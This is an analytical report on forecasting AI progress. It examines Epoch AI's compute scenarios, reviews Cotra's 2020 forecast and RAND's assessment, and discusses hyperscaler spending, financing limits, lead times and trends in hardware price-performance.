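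Epoch AI checked its spending scenarios against electricity supply. In the draft scenarios, the largest training cluster in 2030 cost $300 billion in the median case and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch added up every training run in the forecast, converted the total into chips and power, and found that both cases needed too much power, so it cut the figures to $200 billion and $1 trillion. The training runs in the revised scenarios would need about 50 gigawatts in the median case and 700 in the aggressive one, while Epoch expected all the world's AI data centres to have around 100. The aggressive scenario requires supply to match the highest projection Epoch found and nearly all of it to go to training, which Epoch calls plausible but unlikely.

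The median case may leave less spare power than it appears to, because it assumes that half of all AI power goes to training notable models. In 2024, OpenAI used less than a tenth of its research compute for the final training runs of released models. If experiments and inference keep using most of the power, it will limit training runs sooner than Epoch's check suggests. An estimated limit on power can also be too low, because companies that badly want more power will pay to have it built.

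### Pooling published estimates

When several estimates of a quantity exist, a forecaster can average them or use their spread as the range. Published estimates of algorithmic progress, for example, run from 1.8x to 5.3x a year. Both methods work best when the estimates measure the same thing and do not share mistakes.

Kumar and Manning estimated the growth rate of compute used for AI by averaging two figures. Total training compute in their database had grown 6.3x a year. A 2024 forecast by Dean gave 3.4x, by multiplying growth in the stock of usable computing power (2.25x) by growth in the share of it that goes to AI (1.5x). Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, which produced an average of 4.1x, and they acknowledged that this weighting was subjective.

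They then varied the growth rate around 4.1x with a standard deviation of 0.5. The historical rate of 6.3x is more than four standard deviations higher, so the simulations almost never used a rate that high. After four years, the two sources' projections differ by a factor of about 12, and averaging their rates removed most of that difference. They could have kept it by having each simulation use one source's rate or the other's, with Dean's drawn three times as often. An appendix shows results for other weightings.

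Published estimates can also all be wrong in the same direction. Kumar and Manning assumed, following Dean, that 40% of AI compute goes to training released models, and they noted that in *GATE* 90% goes to training in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models used only about 7% of the company's combined research and inference compute that year. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since *GATE* has no separate category for experiments, and OpenAI is only one company. Still, a range of 40 to 90% would have excluded OpenAI's figure, which is the best documented.

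### Asking experts, and using one's own judgement

Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff for their median, 10th and 90th percentile forecasts of two inputs, including investment in the largest training run in 2028. The average answers roughly matched the scenarios. This comparison can help catch mistakes, but colleagues who study the same data every day are likely to share blind spots.

Larger surveys include more points of view, but their answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording the same definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. These questions were about dates, but there is little reason to think experts answer questions about growth rates more consistently. Even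 financial analysts make errors about capital expenditure, which companies report every quarter.

Forecasting platforms check forecasts against outcomes, which surveys usually do not. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 111 questions about AI on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. An earlier analysis of 64 questions found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd expected faster progress than actually occurred.

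However, a scored question needs a clear answer, which pushes organisers towards narrow topics. In one large tournament, forecasters answered questions about several inputs to Cotra's model. The question about algorithms was how much training efficiency would improve on ImageNet, a test of image classification, by 2024 and 2030. Using that answer to estimate the cost of training a transformative system later in the century requires another large assumption.

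Modellers fill the remaining gaps with their own judgement, and they can also use it to correct the result. In his own forecast from December 2025, one developer of the AI Futures Model moved its median date for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His main reasons were possible shortages of training data and mistakes in the model that he could not identify. He had made a similar adjustment to the group's previous model and thought the later date had held up better.

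A modeller who chooses ranges by judgement can work backwards from the answer, adjusting an input until the model gives a date they find plausible. Readers who see only the final range can't tell whether this happened.

### A few contrasting scenarios

A scenario is a full set of input values with a story about why they would occur together. Epoch AI built three:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
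|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models in 2030 with over 10% of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Result: notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario extends past trends. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building, are disappointed with the results and stop increasing their investment. Only one or two developers maintain that level of spending. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to earn trillions of dollars within a decade, and developers build faster by avoiding bureaucratic delays.

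Epoch randomly samples three other inputs within each scenario, using the same distributions in every scenario: price-performance, the length of training runs, and how compute is spread across models. The last of these affects the results more than investment does, but Epoch based the scenarios on investment because it is easier to define and interpret.

Contrasting scenarios are easy to understand and discuss, but they do not come with probabilities. Epoch combined low investment with a high concentration of compute because this gives the lowest count, and says this combination is not necessarily likely. So a regulator should not read 61 and 528 as the ends of an 80% or 90% interval.

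Epoch also tested its method on past data. Forecasts for 2024 were off by an average of 5 models when the data ended in 2022 and by 8.5 when it ended in 2019. But in that test, Epoch extended the past trend in training compute instead of deriving compute from investment, so the test provides little evidence about whether $30 billion to $1 trillion is a good range.

### Cotra's forecast and its record

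Cotra's 2020 report used most of these methods, and enough time has passed to check some of her choices. According to the early review *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked her to find out when human-level AI would arrive, because it was interested in funding AI safety.

She put most of her work into the compute requirement. She made six estimates, based on comparisons such as the computation in a human lifetime or in the whole of evolution, and combined them into one wide probability distribution. For the compute that developers could afford, she used three schedules:

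| Input | Cotra's schedule | Ceiling | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then 1.41x a year | 1% of the leading economy's output | About 3x a year |
| Operations per dollar | 4 × 10^17 in 2025, then 1.32x a year | 10^24 | 4 × 10^17 in 2023, growing about 1.3x a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.26x to 1.41x a year | Separate for each of the six estimates | About 3x a year |

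She needed the ceilings because her schedules ran to 2100. Spending that doubles every two years from $1 billion would exceed the output of the United States before 2060. With the ceiling, spending growth slows in the early 2040s to the growth rate of the economy, which she put at 3% a year. The hardware ceiling takes effect only in the late 2070s, so it had little influence on a median date in the early 2050s. Algorithmic progress that halves the requirement every two and a half years would reduce it a billionfold by 2100, so she limited the total improvement.

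Cotra's projected rate of hardware progress has held up very well so far. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that she was too optimistic in extending that rate for 50 years, and this may still turn out to be right.

Spending is harder to judge. If the $61 million cost of the largest run in 2023 grew 3x a year, it would have reached about $550 million in 2025. Epoch AI also measures the purchase price of the hardware, which was about $3 billion for the largest cluster at the start of 2025. Cotra's $1 billion is between the two, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says her spending estimate was close. The slowdown she projected after 2025 looks more doubtful. Her projection reaches $200 billion around 2040, while Epoch's median scenario reaches that figure in 2030, although Epoch's figure is for the hardware rather than a single run.

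Her large error, on algorithmic progress, began with her main source, the AlexNet study. It found that the compute needed halved every 16 months across six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, a gain of 1.68x a year. A second source, which she knew mainly through a colleague's summary, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She chose a slower rate than the one for the classifiers because researchers had been able to work directly on those narrow benchmarks, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need advances in several areas at once. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this input and had spent less time on it than on any of the others.

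On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's downward adjustment explains about 30% of the gap between her rate of 1.3x a year and the actual 3x. The rest came from the evidence she adjusted, which measured progress in matching AlexNet's performance. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy task.

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which neither had included.

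The comment on Cotra's draft makes the more basic criticism that her three schedules were single values. The final distribution therefore left out her uncertainty about prices, spending and algorithms, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. The retrospective suggests that ranges for these inputs would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis and shown how much they mattered. That is probably true, but a range for algorithmic progress based on her sources would still have been too low. The study of image classifiers gave 1.68x a year, and the fastest halving time in her second source, 13 months, gives only 1.9x. She could have included 3x only by suspecting that her sources were unrepresentative.

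The six estimates of the requirement mattered less, although she spent most of her time on them. According to the retrospective, using only the most plausible one, which is based on a human brain that plans over hours to days, hardly changes the forecast.

Davidson's model inherited the same problem. In 2025, John Crox replaced its inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and projections based on companies' plans. According to the retrospective, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030. The equations did not change, so the new inputs account for the whole 13-year shift. The retrospective notes that 2030 matches current opinion, but this is only mildly reassuring because current opinion draws on much of the same data and could also be wrong.

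### RAND's assessment

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field for RAND and found that a few people or single teams built the influential models, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. Crox's work is a partial exception because he compared inputs with outcomes, but he did not test Davidson's equations. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as highly robust signals, the continuation of scaling laws as moderately robust, and specific dates as weak. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they have been.

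The report also describes the models as extremely sensitive to their inputs, and it seems to overstate this when it says that modest changes in the biological estimates can move Cotra's date by decades. After spending reaches its ceiling in her schedules, effective compute still grows about 1.8x a year until the other ceilings take effect. During that period, a tenfold change in the compute requirement moves the date by about four years, and moving it by two decades takes a roughly 100,000-fold change. The biological estimates do differ by many orders of magnitude, but the report's claim is about modest changes.

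Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the RAND report. The human researchers supplied outlines, checked every citation and revised the text. They corrected references to nonexistent papers and claims that overstated a source's confidence, among other faults. They describe the result as a synthesis of existing literature and not a systematic review, so it is best read as an informed opinion on these models, not a new test of them.

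Their main advice is to use forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools". Planners would prepare for futures that are plausible, serious and difficult to handle without first agreeing on exact probabilities, as defence planners already do for a conflict over Taiwan. They would also decide in advance which observations should make them reconsider, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Deciding what is plausible still requires choosing ranges, but exact probabilities matter less. A planner who followed this advice in 2020 could have prepared for artificial general intelligence around 2030, even though Cotra's forecast gave dates that early less than a 10% chance.

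## Spending on computing power

Spending is the easiest of the three factors to observe but is easy to misread, because "AI spending" can mean the cost of one training run, a laboratory's total spending on compute, the capital expenditure of the big cloud companies, or total world investment in AI. The largest of these is several hundred times the smallest, and they have grown at different rates.

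### From one training run to the world total

Epoch AI puts the cost of the largest training run of 2023 at $61 million, based on what it would have cost to rent the chips for the length of the run. Developers rarely publish such figures for newer models, so outsiders often start from the price of the whole training system, including its buildings and networking. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay, estimates $4 to 5 billion for a 2024 system of 100,000 chips. It estimates $22 to 28 billion for the 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips planned for OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026.

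A single run uses only a small part of such a system's life. If a $25 billion system lasts five years and a run occupies it for three and a half months, the run accounts for 6% of that life, or about $1.5 billion before electricity. Growth of 3x a year from $61 million gives nearly the same figure for 2026, $1.6 billion. Treating the system's price as the cost of the run would overstate that cost by a factor of 17.

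A laboratory's compute budget also pays for experiments and for serving customers. OpenAI expects to spend about $856 billion on compute from 2026 to 2030, according to a presentation seen by the Financial Times and described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. It expects $840 billion of revenue over that period, less than it would spend on compute alone. Another $262 billion of other costs brings the shortfall to $278 billion. In February 2026 the compute target was around $600 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says 856bn*. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, gave an intermediate figure of $750 billion in July. The plan grew by 43% in five months, so it is a poor guide to 2030, though it shows that the company was revising upward.

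How much of this would go to research is less clear. The Instapundit blog post *HEY, BIG SPENDER* quotes a press report on an earlier OpenAI plan, in which spending on compute for training and research rises from about $25 billion in 2026 to $121 billion in 2028, increases slightly in 2029 and then falls. These figures are second-hand and already out of date. If the current plan follows a similar pattern, OpenAI expects its research spending to grow about 2.2x a year for two years and then level off.

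Laboratories rent most of their compute from hyperscalers, the companies that run worldwide networks of data centres. Five of them (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) account for most of the spending. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts hyperscaler spending at $97 billion in 2020, $159 billion in 2022, $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. The five companies' forecasts for 2026 add up to $801 billion, according to a paper by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh cited in The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). Some of this spending is on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

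World AI investment also includes spending by smaller cloud companies, governments and everyone else. The Swiss bank UBS forecast in November that the total would be about $1 trillion in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX account for 80% of that total, and "neoclouds", younger companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, account for 8%. Goldman Sachs estimates 2026 investment at 0.9% of world output, which is also roughly $1 trillion.

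| Quantity | Level | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (rental cost) | $61 million in 2023, perhaps $1.5 billion on a 2026 system | About 3x a year |
| One laboratory's compute (OpenAI) | $856 billion planned for 2026–2030, or $171 billion a year | Plan raised 43% between February and July 2026 |
| Capital expenditure of five hyperscalers | About $800 billion in 2026 | 1.7x a year since 2023 |
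| World AI investment | About $1 trillion in 2026 | 2.4x in 2026, by UBS's estimates |

These amounts overlap, so adding them together would count some spending twice. When Oracle builds a data centre that OpenAI rents, Oracle records the capital expenditure as it builds, and OpenAI pays for it over the following years. The table also shows that the largest run has grown faster than total spending, which is possible only while its share of the total rises.

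### What keeps spending growing

Laboratories have been able to plan on this scale because their revenue has grown very fast. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 7.5 in 2026 up to August, although growth normally slows as companies get bigger.

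Part of this may be a one-time gain. You and Bye point out that ChatGPT's launch brought a similar jump, after which OpenAI's growth fell back to 3x a year. They add that programming agents may have brought another jump when they became good enough in late 2025. Growth may already have slowed a little in 2026, because the two companies nearly doubled their revenue in the first quarter and then took about four months to double it again. The dates and amounts are too rough to be sure. The total is also somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

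Demand for cloud computing is strong too. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew 103% over the year at Google Cloud, 62% at Oracle's cloud business and 48% at Microsoft's Azure. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have $1.7 trillion of unfulfilled cloud contracts, according to newmoney's *Goldman Sachs*, a Greek press report. But this evidence partly overlaps with the evidence from the laboratories' revenue, because some of the demand comes from the laboratories. Morgan Stanley expected Amazon's backlog to grow by $110 billion in one quarter, mainly because of large contracts with private AI laboratories, according to 莊's *大摩看好AI軍備競賽！*, a Taiwanese news report. If OpenAI's revenue disappoints, some of the backlog will be worth less than it appears.

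Competition can keep spending up even when returns are uncertain, because a company may lose customers to a rival if it builds too little and can usually rent out any surplus. In late 2025, UBS wrote that the race to artificial general intelligence could mean that infrastructure spending no longer tracks what applications earn in the near term.

Higher prices have also raised spending without adding compute. In July 2026, Morgan Stanley raised its spending forecasts by 9% for 2027 and 10% for 2028, and 莊 reports that the immediate reason was a rise of about a fifth in chip-related costs. A forecaster who multiplies the higher spending by an old trend in price-performance will overstate the compute it buys.

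### Cash flow, debt and the size of the economy

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for everything out of the cash their businesses generate. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, calculates that this ended in 2026:

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 (company forecasts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the five companies | $97 billion | $416 billion | $801 billion |
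| Operating cash flow left after it | $155 billion | $187 billion | −$93 billion |
| Capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow | 38% | 69% | 113% |

Individual companies differ widely from the average. Alphabet and Microsoft will still spend slightly less than their cash flow, while Amazon will spend 36% more than its cash flow and Oracle 138% more.

The figures imply that operating cash flow grew about 19% a year from 2020 to 2025 and 17% in 2026. If it grows 18% a year from here, it will reach about $835 billion in 2027 and $985 billion in 2028. Goldman Sachs expects the five companies to spend $1.2 trillion and $1.4 trillion in those years, so they would need roughly $365 billion and $415 billion in outside funding, before paying any dividends. If spending continued to grow by 90% a year, they would need about $1.9 trillion in outside funding in 2028.

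Their bond sales have so far been much smaller. Mondaq's *The Financing Problem Behind the AI Infrastructure Boom* reports that the five largest hyperscalers sold $121 billion of US bonds in 2025, against an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years, and more than $121 billion in the first half of 2026. Bank of America expects about $140 billion a year over the next three years. JPMorgan expects $300 billion a year for AI and data centres as a whole. Faster growth in cash flow, new shares or leases could close the gap. But lenders can refuse to fund the spending, a limit the companies don't face when they use their own cash reserves.

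Much of the outside money goes through leases, joint ventures and companies set up to own a single project. The six largest hyperscalers now have more than $1.2 trillion in total lease commitments for data centres, according to figures from the credit-rating agency Moody's reported by Fortune (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh argues that these arrangements make more funding available but also increase leverage and hide obligations. If AI demand fell short, the losses would spread to banks, insurers and funds that may not know how exposed they are. He doesn't predict a crisis, and writes that strong growth in AI applications could support the investment.

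He bases his estimate of the whole American buildout on a cost of about $41 billion for a data-centre campus that uses one gigawatt of power. He expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and to have partly built another 118. The completed campuses would cost about $7.5 trillion, and work on the unfinished ones would bring the total to $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032. That is 3.6% of US output a year, compared with 2.2% a year for railways between 1870 and 1890.

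Residential investment peaked at 6.6% of US output in 2005, while Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects hyperscaler spending to reach about 3% from 2027 to 2029. Asianet Newsable reports his calculation that AI's share is rising by 0.85 percentage points a year, compared with 0.5 points in the fastest phase of the housing boom. The size of the economy therefore sets no hard limit on AI spending at its present level. But houses last for decades, while hyperscalers assume that their servers last five or six years. Kshirsagar (2026) considers even that assumption questionable in *Does the Current AI Buildout Depend on an Automation Agenda?*. A country that spends 3% of its output on chips has to spend much of that again a few years later just to maintain its capacity.

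### Lead times

Spending also takes time to add computing power. Morgan Stanley's analysts say a data centre now takes up to three years from the start of construction to opening. According to Mondaq, the wait for a US grid connection is commonly two to six years, and up to seven in crowded regions. Local opposition has delayed or cancelled $286 billion of US projects since 2025, according to Morgan Stanley figures reported in The Tribune's *AI spending growth seen slowing sharply by 2028, marking shift towards software*.

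Epoch AI argues that lead times lengthen as projects grow. A small cluster fits into an existing data centre, a larger one needs its own building, and an even larger one may need its own power plant. Longer lead times could slow spending even if investors had unlimited money, because they have to decide earlier and with less information.

Suppose a company will pay for a cluster three times as expensive as its last one, but only after seeing what the last one achieved. Spending on the largest cluster then grows 3x a year if a cluster takes one year to build, 1.7x if it takes two, and 1.4x if it takes three, even though the company's appetite for risk is the same in each case.

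A company can avoid the delay by ordering the next cluster before the last one is finished. The lease commitments and OpenAI's five-year plan suggest that companies often do this. They then commit money before seeing the results they are counting on, and the longer the lead time, the more of these commitments they hold at once. Whether the slowdown Epoch describes happens therefore depends on how long investors will tolerate this, which is hard to predict from construction schedules.

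Long lead times for data centres make the next year or two easier to forecast, but they also delay the effect of a change in companies' plans. If companies decide in 2027 to stop expanding, new data centres will probably keep opening until 2029 or 2030.

### The autumn 2026 forecasts

Several banks expect spending to rise steeply again in 2027 and then almost level off.

| Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 |
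|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, November | World AI investment | $1.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 40% | 7% |
| Goldman Sachs, September | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta | $0.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 54% | 12% |
| Morgan Stanley, September | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | | | | 61% | 14% |
| Analysts' consensus, from Vanguard | Hyperscalers | $0.78 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | about 42% | about 9% |

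Morgan Stanley's *Buying the AI Infrastructure Dip* gives almost the same spending amounts as Goldman for the five largest US technology companies. In the consensus figures, spending stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030. According to Mint, a Wells Fargo analyst told clients that "most investors now agree that AI capex will likely slow meaningfully in 2028".

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all these analysts work from the same company announcements and read each other's forecasts. They also expect a slowdown for different reasons. Goldman Sachs cites the need to borrow and shortages of power, labour and memory chips. Morgan Stanley expects demand for compute to exceed supply for many years, so it attributes the slowdown largely to limits on how fast companies can build.

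When growth in spending slows, growth in compute purchases slows less, because each dollar buys more compute every year. UBS forecasts spending of $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, a rise of 7%. If price-performance rises by an illustrative 1.4x a year, companies buy 1.07 × 1.4 = 1.5 times as much compute in 2028 as in 2027. In 2027, when spending grows 40%, they buy 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 times as much as in 2026. Growth in compute purchases therefore falls from 96% a year to 50%.

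Growth in the stock of installed chips slows even less, because 2028's purchases add to the chips companies already own. If 2026 purchases count as one unit, companies add about two units in 2027 and three in 2028. If UBS's $423 billion for 2025 is the starting stock and no chips are retired, the total rises from 1.3 units at the end of 2026 to 3.3 a year later and 6.2 at the end of 2028, so it still grows 1.9x in 2028. These calculations assume that a constant share of spending goes to chips and that hardware prices follow the trend, which they did not in 2026.

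Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast of a record-breaking boom is nearly the same as the banks' forecast of a slowdown. Subtracting about $0.4 trillion for 2025 and $0.8 trillion for 2026 from his $10.3 trillion total leaves $9.1 trillion for 2027 to 2032, or about $1.5 trillion a year. Spending could therefore reach the banks' 2028 level, stay there through 2032, and still be larger relative to the economy than spending on the railways was.

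### Earlier predictions of a slowdown

People have predicted the end of this growth before. In 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the growth of training compute could not continue for long and that a slowdown might already have begun. It cited the cost of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and the difficulty of coordinating very large numbers of processors. CSET expected researchers to shift partly from using ever more compute towards better algorithms and narrower applications.

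CSET's claim that growth in compute would slow was arguably correct. The largest model of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model from 2012, which is growth of 5.3x a year. Epoch AI puts growth since 2018 at 4.2x a year. But the slowdown was smaller than a reader in 2022 would have expected, and developers did not turn away from compute. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure fell by 3% in 2023, then grew fivefold over the next three years.

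Financial analysts made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. In September 2025, their consensus for hyperscaler spending in 2026 was $433 billion, according to Mint. This implied that growth would slow from the roughly 50% expected for 2025 to about 20% in 2026. After the next quarterly results, the consensus rose to $527 billion, Goldman Sachs reported. By autumn 2026, the companies were planning to spend about $800 billion.

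The figures being compared should cover the same companies. The figure of roughly $725 billion for 2026 that circulated in the spring covers only Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The analysts' $433 billion probably also includes Oracle. The same source gives $158 billion for 2022, which is almost exactly Vanguard's figure, and Vanguard's figures for 2020 and 2025 match Van Nieuwerburgh's totals for all five companies. If so, the $433 billion should be compared with $800 billion, which means the analysts were too low by a factor of 1.85 rather than 1.67.

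UBS's forecasts show the same pattern. In November 2025, UBS expected world AI investment to reach $571 billion in 2026 (*Why UBS thinks the AI rally has much further to run*, 2025) and $1.3 trillion only by 2030. A year later, it expected $1 trillion for 2026 and more than $1.3 trillion for 2027. Its forecast for 2027 rose from $990 billion in mid-2026 to $1.4 trillion in November. The predicted slowdown has tended to remain a year or two away.

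Analysts' record of underestimating spending is a good reason to think that spending in 2027 and 2028 may exceed their forecasts, perhaps by several hundred billion dollars, but a weak reason to expect another doubling. Multiplying Goldman's 2028 forecast of $1.4 trillion by the same factor of 1.85 would give $2.6 trillion. That is more than 7% of US output, a larger share than the housing boom reached at its peak. In 2025, the hyperscalers still had almost a third of their operating cash flow to spare and could surprise analysts just by spending it, but they no longer have that reserve.

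### A funding limit around 2029

*Slowdown After 2028* makes a more specific prediction about the largest training system rather than total spending. The computing speed of such systems grew about 3.55x a year from 2022 to 2026, and their cost has recently grown about 2.35x a year. At that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay describes the first amount as borderline plausible and the second as unaffordable unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, funding would stop growing around 2029, and training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022–2028 would then take until about 2050.

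The 2028 step looks easier now than it did when the essay appeared. Meta alone plans to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Spread over three years, a $140 billion system would cost less than $50 billion a year, which any of the largest spenders could afford.

The 2030 step still looks very hard. Spending $770 billion over three years of construction would take about $257 billion a year, while Morgan Stanley expects Amazon's total spending in 2028 to be $318 billion. A laboratory could rent the system instead. Over a five-year life, the rent would be at least $154 billion a year, or 44% of the $350 billion of revenue that OpenAI hopes for in 2030. That is conceivable, but the owner would first have to raise $770 billion based on one tenant's promise to pay. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have weaker credit than the hyperscalers. OpenAI may also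 use up its latest funding round, of $122 billion, in 2028, so investors would be deciding whether to continue just as the largest system was due to become several times more expensive.

A date of about 2029 therefore seems right if AI revenue disappoints. How likely that is depends on what counts as disappointing. Goldman Sachs estimates that customers would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the hyperscalers to earn a satisfactory return. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is higher, at $3.7 trillion a year by 2032, because it covers the whole American buildout. He compares this with about $100 billion in revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that revenue has to grow roughly 80% a year, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. But he is comparing a requirement for the whole industry with the revenue of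 two companies. You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion for all generative AI, which would require growth of about 63% a year.

You and Bye also describe how growth would slow if AI companies matured like other technology companies, from 3x a year to 2x, then 1.5x, then 1.2x to 1.3x. Starting from $105 billion in August 2026, with one more year of tripling and a final rate of 1.25x, OpenAI and Anthropic would together pass $1 trillion in 2030 and reach about $1.8 trillion in 2032. Without that year of tripling, they would reach about $770 billion in 2032, lower by a factor of 2.4. The rest of the industry would add something to both figures. Growth could therefore slow in this way and still satisfy Goldman's test, while falling well short of Van Nieuwerburgh's.

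Whether AI companies could earn enough revenue also depends on how much AI adds to the economy. Kshirsagar uses scenarios from the Anthropic Institute in which AI adds $540 billion to US output in 2030 in a modest case and $2.8 trillion in a substantial one. In the modest case, $1 trillion of revenue would be nearly twice the US gain. Some of that revenue would come from other countries, but AI companies would have to take the remaining shortfall from money that now goes to wages or other businesses. In the substantial case, they would need a bit more than a third of the gain. *Slowdown After 2028* does not put a number on transformative success, but funding for a $770 billion system probably becomes possible somewhere between these two cases.

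Growth after funding reaches its limit might also be somewhat faster than the essay's 1.4x a year. One commenter suggests that chip makers' profit margins would shrink once demand stopped rising. According to the reply under the essay, removing nearly all of the margin would save less than 3 of the 22 years. Another commenter estimates growth from chip production instead of spending and gets about 1.56x a year, assuming factories keep expanding.

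Both figures assume that spending stays level after it stops growing, but investment often falls after a boom. US residential investment dropped from 6.2% of output in early 2006 to 3% by the end of 2008, and Slok warns that AI investment could shrink as fast as it grew. If spending halved over two years while price-performance improved by a factor of 1.4 each year, companies would buy about as much compute at the end of that period as at the start.

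## Hardware improvement and physical supply

If spending on AI levels off around 2028, as the banks expect, a year's budget will buy more compute only if computation gets cheaper. Forecasters usually assume that a dollar spent on hardware will keep buying 1.3 or 1.4 times as much computing speed each year. Whether that is reasonable depends on how chip designers achieved past gains and which methods they can use again. Growth in compute also depends on factories making enough chips and power grids supplying enough electricity to run them.

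### Price, power and total capacity

Price-performance depends on both engineering and what sellers charge, while energy efficiency, or computing speed per watt, depends only on engineering. Total installed computing power is the combined speed of all the AI chips in use. It grows whenever companies install chips faster than they retire old ones, even if the new chips are no better. Analysts often express it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022.

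An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar spent on H100s bought 25% more computing speed at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, according to Epoch AI's figures. The chip's energy efficiency did not change, because the hardware was the same.

The computing power sold each year can also grow because buyers spend more or because each dollar buys more. In the same data, spending on AI chips tripled in 2024 and price-performance rose 23%, so buyers got about 3.8 times as much computing speed as in 2023, mostly because they spent more. In 2025, spending rose only 63% but price-performance rose 91%, so buyers got 3.1 times as much speed as in 2024. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that growth came from better price-performance.

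### How fast hardware is improving

| Measure | Growth per year | 90% interval | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of AI chips sold | 1.49x | 1.36–1.66x | 2023–2025 |
| Price-performance of AI chips in 32-bit arithmetic | 1.39x | 1.27–1.54x | 2010–2023 |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers | 1.34x | 1.25–1.43x | 2019–2025 |
| Total installed computing power | 3.3x | 2.7–4.1x | Since 2022 |

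For the first row, Epoch AI added up the advertised speed of the chips sold in each quarter, covering 24 kinds, and divided it by what buyers paid in constant dollars. Performance per dollar rose at just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Twelve quarters that contain one big change of generation are a weak basis for a long forecast, and the real uncertainty is probably wider than the interval. Performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. That is 1.32x a year, which seems a safer starting point for a forecast of ten years or more.

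Estimates of annual growth in energy efficiency differ slightly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which matches its title. Epoch AI's later overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be 29% a year. It also compares Nvidia's A100 (2020) with its B200 (2024), a threefold gain that works out to 32% a year. A range of 1.3x to 1.4x a year covers all of these estimates.

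The estimate that installed computing power grows 3.3x a year comes from *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, a 2026 summary of Epoch AI's data. It probably overstates current growth, because the period it covers includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT appeared. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If that rate continues, growth in total installed computing power will gradually fall to 2.5x a year.

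Individual AI supercomputers have grown at a similar pace. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 of these systems and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. From 2019 to 2025:

- computing speed grew 2.5x a year (90% interval 2.4–2.7x)
- the number of chips grew 1.6x (1.5–1.8x), and the speed of each chip also grew 1.6x (1.5–1.7x)
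- hardware cost grew 1.9x (1.8–2.1x)
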